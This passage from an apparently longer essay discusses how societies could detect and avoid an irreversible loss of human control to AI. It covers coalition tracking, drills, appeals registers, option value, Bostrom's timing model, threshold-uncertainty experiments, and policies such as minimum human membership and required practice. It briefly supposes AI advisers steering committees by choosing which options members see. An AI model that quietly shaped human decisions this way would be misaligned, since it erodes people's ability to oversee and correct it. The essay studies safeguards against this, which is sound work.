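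A one-day outage may also test very little, because most claims can wait a day. In a month-long outage people would run out of money, but such outages are rare, and nobody would want to cause one just to get data. Companies routinely log how long their systems are down, but it is harder to find out how well the staff coped.

The colonoscopy studies come closer to the right measurement, since they recorded how well doctors worked without AI after it had become available to them. They cover only one procedure, and their results conflict.

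### Counting coalitions and auditing models

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations and governments track the human composition of decisive coalitions over time. This is easy for a formal committee, because anyone with the rules and the list of members can calculate it. Tracking would reveal the arrival of a fourth AI member on the seven-seat committee even if the minutes looked no different from the year before.

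Coalition measures based on a committee's list of members would miss members who have a vote but always follow their AI adviser. The committee could test for this by sometimes withholding the recommendation from members chosen at random. If those members vote quite differently from the others, the adviser has more influence than the list suggests. The test would not show whether the committee could manage without the adviser. The coalition measures are only a proposal so far, and tracking them for a whole country would involve thousands of bodies, many of which settle things informally before they vote.

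Boudreaux also says that he and his colleagues are developing "agency audits", still unfinished as of June 2026, which would assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. Such an audit could be done before anyone depends on the model. But a model's effect depends heavily on who uses it. The same system might be harmless in an office that keeps its 50 caseworkers, while an office that has dismissed them might be unable to stop using it. Auditors who assess one model at a time could also pass a hundred models whose combined effect nobody would have approved, which is the danger Boudreaux himself stresses.

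Outsiders would also need a way to check the results. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes how inspectors told apart two Soviet missiles that looked identical by the neutrons their warheads gave off. AI has no comparable physical measurement that could reveal a harmful outcome in advance.

RAND's proposal to benchmark "reversibility capacity" comes closest to a way of detecting the threshold in advance. An organisation would assess whether it could restore human decision-making, and would have to maintain the expertise, institutional knowledge and means of deliberation to do so. The benefits office could start by listing its trained caseworkers, the files it owns and the notice period in its AI contract. But the list could overstate the office's capacity, because 12 of the 50 caseworkers may have forgotten the rules and the files may open only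 in the vendor's software. The benchmark is still a recommendation, with no published results for organisations to compare themselves with.

### Appeals that change nothing

Sahoo argues that appeals can hide the loss of human control, an effect he calls "legitimacy laundering". When thousands of claimants challenge an AI system's decisions, many people would take this as a sign that humans still have some control.

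Suppose 1,000 people appeal to the benefits office in a year, an AI auditor reviews every case, and three people win. The office publishes all 1,000 cases in a register. When it later asks the council to let AI decide the hardest claims too, it can cite the register as proof of careful oversight. According to Sahoo, people see that their objections are on record but don't notice that the reviewers are AI systems and that almost nobody succeeds.

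Appeals also need people who can maintain the register, understand the decisions and speak with some authority. Delegation weakens all three, so Sahoo expects the procedures to work worst when people need them most. In his simulation, appeals and similar safeguards postpone irreversibility from about year 18 to about year 25. But his equation leaves out rebuilding, so safeguards in it can only delay irreversibility, not prevent it.

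He presents no data on real appeals, and three successes in 1,000 might mean that the original decisions were good. He treats a fall in challenges as a sign of erosion, but claimants may also complain less because they have less to complain about. Planted errors would help here as well. If inspectors appeal against 50 decisions they know to be wrong and win only two, the procedure is failing, whatever the register shows. Inspectors could also check whether a successful appeal ever changes the rule behind the decision, because claimants can win individual cases for years without influencing the rules.

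### A capacity that shows only in use

Most of these measures can't show whether people could recover control, because that becomes visible only when they try. A union that hasn't gone on strike for 30 years may be so strong that employers always give in, or so weak that it doesn't dare, and the strike statistics would be the same in either case. The House of Lords learned how weak its veto was only by using it in 1909.

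The first test of whether people can take back control from AI may come too late. If a benefits office first tries to work without its AI system after the system has wrongly refused 10,000 claims, it may only then learn that it needs caseworkers and can't replace the ones it lost.

How early a warning has to come depends on how long rebuilding takes. In the lake, the warning came more than a year ahead. That would be enough time for an office that can train caseworkers in six months, but not for a hospital that needs ten years to train radiologists. For democracies, *U-turns* (Nord, 2025) suggests that acting within four to six years of the start of a decline seems critical. A society that needed ten years of data to be sure of a trend would miss that window.

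### Drills and partial reversals

People can test their capacity to win back control before they need it. Scheffer and colleagues point out that a very small deliberate shock can show how fast a system recovers, so the test need not push the system over the threshold.

Suppose the benefits office receives 400 claims a day. Once every three months, without notice, it withholds a random 40 of them from the AI system and gives them to its caseworkers. Each caseworker can decide eight claims in an eight-hour day, so a team of 20 finishes the 40 claims in two hours and a team of five needs the whole day. If the office records only whether the claims were finished by the evening, it will still pass the drill after three quarters of the team has left. If it records how long they took, it can see the decline after the first few resignations. It can also calculate that handling all 400 claims without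 AI would take 50 caseworkers, 30 more than the full team.

During a drill, some claimants wait longer, and some may get worse decisions than the AI system would have given them. But caseworkers who decide real claims four times a year keep some of their skill, so the drills slightly improve the ability they measure.

However, a passed drill shows only that people have the skills to take over, not that they have the leverage a real recovery needs. The vendor has no reason to obstruct a drill, because it knows the system will be back tomorrow. The managers don't need a new budget, and the council doesn't need to win an argument.

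A partial reversal tests more of this. The office might take all housing claims back from the AI system for two years, or move them to another vendor. It would have to hire people, get its files back from the current vendor and keep going when the first mistakes reached the newspapers. If the vendor refuses to hand over the files, the office learns that recovery depends on the vendor's permission, and it learns this while it still has other ways to apply pressure. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic were partial reversals of a sort, but no outside owner blocked them.

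### From one office to a country

A successful drill in one office is good evidence about that office for perhaps a year or two. It is weaker evidence about other offices, and much weaker evidence about all of them together.

Random selection helps with the first gap. If inspectors choose 30 offices at random for surprise drills and all 30 pass, they can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about a tenth of all offices would fail. If offices volunteer instead, inspectors can learn very little from the result, since those with no caseworkers left are unlikely to come forward.

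But this only covers offices that recover one at a time. Suppose a region has ten offices, each of which needs 50 caseworkers to run without AI, and 80 trained caseworkers in total. Every office can pass its own drill by borrowing staff from the others. If all ten use the same AI system and that system has to be shut down, only one office can keep running. Electricity grids have a similar problem. Operators test whether certain power stations can restart without outside power, but they don't black out a whole country to test whether the whole grid would restart.

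A region could go further and run a drill in all ten offices in the same week, which would reveal the shortage of caseworkers. But it wouldn't show whether voters could agree on what to take back, whether courts would enforce their decision against the owners of the AI systems, or whether a strike would work if the courts didn't enforce it. A country can test some of this by withdrawing one AI system that its owner wants to keep, but winning that dispute doesn't prove it could win a hundred such disputes at once.

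A failed drill is stronger evidence about the country than a successful one. If an office fails a week-long drill despite advance notice, extra money and first choice of the region's caseworkers, all ten offices together are very unlikely to get through a month.

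## How should people act if they cannot locate the threshold?

Societies will probably have to decide how much to delegate to AI without knowing where the irreversibility threshold lies. If they guess at a range where it might lie, they can still work out how the risk grows as they delegate more.

### A threshold somewhere between 20 and 60 per cent

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the human share of control is 70 per cent and the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 20 to 60 per cent. Falling to 60 per cent is then safe. Falling to 50 per cent carries a 25 per cent chance of crossing the threshold, because a quarter of its possible positions lie between 50 and 60 per cent.

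The risk of losing more control depends on whether people would notice crossing the threshold. Suppose a crossing would be obvious, perhaps because strikes and votes that used to work would suddenly fail, and people at 50 per cent have seen no such failures. The threshold must then lie between 20 and 50 per cent. Falling to 40 per cent covers ten of those 30 points, so it carries a one-in-three chance of crossing the threshold. If that goes well, the next ten points carry a one-in-two chance, and the ten after that are certain to cross it. Past safety is therefore no reason to take bigger risks, because each safe step leaves fewer places where the threshold could be.

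Now suppose that people get no sign when they cross the threshold, which is more realistic if they find out whether they can recover control only when they try. Reaching 50 per cent without trouble then gives no reassurance. There is a 25 per cent chance that they have already crossed the threshold, and the total risk rises to one half if they go on to 40 per cent. But there is also a 75 per cent chance that they can still recover control, and stopping at 50 per cent instead of 40 avoids 25 percentage points of risk. So a government at 50 per cent has no good reason to carry on just because nothing has gone wrong so far, or because it may be too late anyway.

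All this assumes that a threshold exists. Suppose people think there is an even chance that it doesn't, and suppose they would notice if they crossed it. Letting human control fall from 60 to 50 per cent then carries a 12.5 per cent risk of crossing the threshold, and the next three steps of ten points carry risks of about 14, 17 and 20 per cent. Each safe step would make people more confident that there was no threshold, but the next of these steps would still be riskier.

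Even without finding the threshold, people can also reduce the risk by improving their ability to regain control. If training caseworkers and securing case files lowered the threshold's possible range to between 10 and 50 per cent, a fall to 40 per cent would carry a total risk of 25 per cent instead of 50.

### Paying to keep a choice open

Economists can calculate the value of delaying a decision that can't be undone. Arrow and Fisher (1974) developed the method in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* for natural areas that people might want to build on. Fisher (1997) restates the simplest version in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. Someone decides now whether to develop a piece of land or preserve it. Development is permanent, but if they preserve the land, they can decide again later, when they know more about what it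 is worth. Option value is the extra value of being able to choose after learning more.

Suppose the benefits office is thinking of dismissing its last 20 caseworkers while the AI system decides the claims. This would save 1 million euros this year and 10 million over the following years. There is a one-in-five chance that the system has a serious fault, in which case still having caseworkers after this year would be worth 30 million. If it has no such fault, having them would be worth nothing. The office will know by the end of the year whether the system has the fault.

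If the office had to make a final decision today, it would dismiss them, since that is worth 11 million and keeping them is worth only 6 million on average (a fifth of 30). But waiting a year would let it keep them if there is a fault and dismiss them if there isn't. That is worth 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 10 = 14 million on average, 3 million more than dismissing them now.

Let K be the value of keeping the caseworkers after this year and D the value of dismissing them then. The option value is

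E[max(K, D)] − max(E[K], E[D]) = 14 − 10 = 4 million,

where E is the average over what the office might learn. The office should therefore be willing to pay up to 4 million for the year's delay, which costs it only the 1 million it would have saved.

Option value can't be negative, because someone who learns more can always ignore the new information. It also doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, since the calculation uses plain averages. But as Fisher notes, waiting is worth nothing if nothing is learned from it. The same is true if the new information couldn't change the decision. If the caseworkers were worth only 8 million even with a serious fault, the office would dismiss them either way, and waiting a year would cost it 1 million with no benefit.

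The argument gives only limited support for delay in the case of AI. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives whether or not the development goes ahead, but many faults in an AI system show up only when people use it. An office that refused to use one would learn little by waiting. The office in the example does learn, because it uses the system while keeping its caseworkers. Waiting also won't reveal where the irreversibility threshold is unless people use the time to run drills or watch what happens in countries that have delegated more.

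Option value may also be small. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica, in which uncertainty about the forests' value justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as how to count the forests' benefits to other countries. There seems to be no comparable estimate for human control.

### When waiting does harm

Delay can also cause losses that nobody can undo. If a diagnostic system would have caught a patient's tumour this year, switching it on next year doesn't help that patient. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) remarks that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. So people can't decide whether to wait just by asking which choice could cause an irreversible loss.

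The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the strongest version of this case. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a disease that is otherwise fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most such deaths by curing diseases and ageing. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without it and 1,400 years with it, unless it kills everyone at once. If x is the chance that it does, launching it raises life expectancy when

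(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97 per cent.

That figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If successful AI gave people 60 years instead of 40, the same calculation would justify a risk of at most 33 per cent. When Bostrom assumes that safety improves over time, the best delay is usually no more than a few years, but it depends on how dangerous AI is at the start and how fast the danger falls. The longest delays make sense when safety improves at a moderate rate, because very fast improvement makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow improvement means that waiting achieves little. If the risk is extremely high and hardly falls, the best choice in the model is never to launch.

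In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only people alive now, and warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. He adds in a note to the online version that the best timing all things considered depends on other important factors, which he leaves out. Counting future generations could change the answer a great deal, because a permanent loss of control would affect them too. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as a case for speeding up AI and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

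The model also compares long lives with sudden death and leaves out gradual disempowerment, so a future in which people live for 1,400 years without any say in how the world is run would count as a success. Someone who values control for its own sake, or who doubts that AI systems would keep looking after people they didn't need, would accept much less risk.

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much it lowers the chance of crossing the threshold, how bad crossing it would be, what people lose while they wait, and whose losses count. If people keep human control at 50 per cent for five years and then let it fall to 40 per cent anyway, with no more knowledge or skill than before, they have borne the losses of waiting without any lasting benefit.

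What people delay also matters. Stopping all AI research could delay a cancer drug, but keeping 20 caseworkers at a benefits office would not. Hospitals are a harder case. In the Norwegian colonoscopy study, the less experienced doctors found polyps slightly more often with AI than after losing it, so a rule that made them practise without AI might lead them to miss some patients' polyps.

### Why a hidden threshold undermines cooperation

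People who agree that a threshold is dangerous may still fail to cooperate to avoid it. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested this with 400 students in groups of ten. Each student had 11 euros to spend on chips, ten of which cost 10 cents each and ten a euro each. Every chip contributed paid 5 cents to each member of the group. Each student also had 20 euros that could not be spent, and lost 15 of them if the group contributed too few chips. Before contributing, the students proposed a group total and pledged their own amounts, but neither was binding.

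In one version, everyone knew that the group needed 150 chips. If each student gave 15, they each went home with 32.50 euros, compared with 16 if nobody gave anything. Eight of the ten groups avoided the loss. In another version, the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, and a computerised spinning wheel chose it after the students had contributed. None of the ten groups avoided the loss. On average they contributed 77 chips, too few for even the lowest possible threshold.

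The students could afford to avoid the loss. If everyone in the second version had given all 20 chips, they would have been certain to avoid it and gone home with 30 euros each. But a student who expects the other nine to do that still gains by keeping one expensive chip. Keeping it saves 95 cents (the euro it costs, minus the 5 cents it would have paid back) and raises the chance of losing 15 euros by only one percentage point, which costs 15 cents on average. The same reasoning applies to the next chip and to everyone else. By contrast, when the group needs exactly 150 chips and the others have given 135, keeping one of the last 15 saves at most 95 cents and costs 15 euros.

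Barrett and Dannenberg also ran a version in which the threshold was known but the loss could be anything from 10 to 20 euros, and all ten groups succeeded. People may therefore be able to cooperate without knowing exactly how bad a loss of control would be, but not knowing where the threshold lies is a bigger obstacle.

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) calculate that cooperation can hold only if the range of possible thresholds is no wider than the loss from crossing the threshold divided by what a player saves by keeping a chip. In their experiment the loss was 15 and the saving was 0.95, so the range could be at most about 16 chips wide. They compared five ranges, with ten groups for each.

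| Chips needed | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

A slightly better estimate of the threshold may therefore make no difference. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 saved no groups, although narrowing it from 20 to 10 saved at least one.

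*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes an experiment in which 240 people, in groups of six, tried to raise enough money to reach a threshold. They played for ten rounds, so they could see what the others had done. When the groups knew that the threshold was 120 dollars, 90 per cent of them raised it. When it could be anywhere from 0 to 240 dollars, only 30 per cent raised 120. Some groups got a warning halfway through that narrowed the range. Among groups told it was 84 to 156 dollars, 40 per cent raised 120, and among those told it was 108 to 132, 70 per cent did. With only ten groups in each version, the difference between 30 and 70 per cent could be due to chance, but the warning with the narrower range clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game.

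These success rates are not forecasts for AI. The players knew that a threshold existed and how likely it was to be at each position, and nobody knows either of these things about human control. No player could gain from their group's failure, whereas the owners of AI systems might gain from a loss of control that hurts everyone else. The players were also playing for small sums, and they couldn't pass laws or punish anyone who broke a pledge.

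The incentive that led to the failures could still apply. A country that delegates a little more gets the whole economic benefit, while its decision only slightly raises the chance that humanity crosses a threshold. Its government can sincerely warn about losing control and still delegate more. The students with the hidden threshold acted similarly when they proposed larger totals than the others and then gave about half as much.

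### Minimum levels of human participation

People could agree on a line that everyone can see, even if the real threshold is somewhere else. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider setting a minimum number of people for decisive coalitions in areas such as democratic government, the armed forces and critical infrastructure. They don't give any figures, and think the right minimum depends on what each area needs for its decisions to be legitimate and reversible.

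In the seven-seat committee that decides by simple majority, a minimum of four people would let humans outvote the AI members, but only if all four agreed. With five people, humans could still win if one of them sided with the AI systems. The minimum preserves formal authority, including the authority to withdraw the systems, but not the skills to replace them. An AI system could also still choose which options the committee sees.

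The direct drawbacks are some salaries and slower decisions. These may be minor for a committee that meets once a month and very serious for an air defence system that has seconds to respond. Competition is more likely to lead companies to comply in name only than to get the rule abolished. A company that has to keep four people on a committee can choose four who always accept the AI's recommendation, and it will decide as fast as a rival that leaves the decision to AI. Inspectors would therefore have to count the members and also test whether they think for themselves.

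### Delegation that expires

An expiry clause preserves a regular chance to stop, which even a blocking minority can use. If nobody knows where the threshold is, the length of the term matters too. Suppose the human share falls by two points a year through the range from 60 to 20 per cent in the earlier illustration. With a one-year term, the share falls only two points between decisions, which adds 5 percentage points to the total risk. With a ten-year contract it falls 20 points, which adds 50. Short terms reduce the risk only if people sometimes refuse to renew, because ten one-year terms in a row lower the share as much as one ten-year contract.

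Every review takes time, and a vendor that could lose its contract each year will probably charge more or invest less in the system. A town that reviews its AI systems every year may therefore pay more than a neighbour with a ten-year contract, and its council will be tempted to sign longer contracts too or to renew everything without a real review. The town could limit the cost by using short terms only where a mistake would be hardest to undo, such as a contract that lets an office dismiss its last caseworkers.

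### Required practice without AI

Required practice protects the skills people would need if they refused a renewal. *The enrichment paradox* simulates rules requiring practice in its model of skill and delegation, with AI capability set at 0.9, where 1 is expert level. Without a rule, average human skill ends at 0.159, where 1 is full skill.

| Share of tasks done without AI | Average skill at the end |
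|---|---|
| No rule | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

The 20 per cent rule leaves people with 92 per cent more skill than they would have had without it, but they still lose more than two thirds of their skill. Park and colleagues treat 0.5 as the level at which a society is resilient, and only the 40 per cent rule reaches it. The average also doesn't show how skill is distributed. An office where 30 per cent of the staff are experts could train the rest, while one where everybody is 30 per cent competent might be unable to decide a difficult claim.

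Huang and Vishnoi's model gives an even lower figure. If forgetting is twice as strong as learning and people delegate everything the rule allows, practising on 20 per cent of tasks keeps skill at only about 0.11. Neither model has been tested on such a rule, so the figures are weak grounds for choosing a percentage, though they suggest that one day a week may be too little for a skill that people forget quickly. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, beginners also end up with low skill at lower levels of delegation than experts do, so it would make sense to require more practice from trainees than from people with 20 years' experience.

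*The enrichment paradox* estimates that an AI-free day reduces that day's productivity by about 20 per cent, or 4 per cent of a five-day week. This estimate seems too low for an office whose AI system can clear a whole day's claims in an hour. Such an office would lose less work if caseworkers instead decided a sample of claims by hand, much as in a drill but every week.

Competition weakens this rule. An insurer that keeps its staff in practice, for example, has higher costs every month than one that doesn't, but benefits only if its AI system fails. An authority that licenses all competitors can impose the rule on them all at once. *The enrichment paradox* points to the US Federal Aviation Administration, which already recommends that pilots fly by hand more often during quiet parts of a flight. But most office workers need no licence, and no authority could impose the rule on every country.

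### Making rivals keep to the rules

None of these rules has a natural penalty like the 15 euros in the experiment. A country that drops below an agreed minimum may gain an advantage and see nothing bad happen for years. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that countries facing a hidden threshold should create their own penalties. Their example is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. It restricts trade in ozone-damaging chemicals with countries that haven't joined. If a country would lose more from these restrictions than it would gain by staying out, it will want to join as long as others do.

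A group of countries could do something similar with AI, for example by refusing to buy insurance or medical services from companies that don't keep enough trained people. Inspectors can count trained people and test their skills even though they can't measure a country's distance from the threshold. This would work less well against a country that supplies most of the world's AI systems or chips. If the others stopped trading with it, they might hurt themselves more than they hurt it, and the more they had delegated to its systems, the harder it would be for them to stop.
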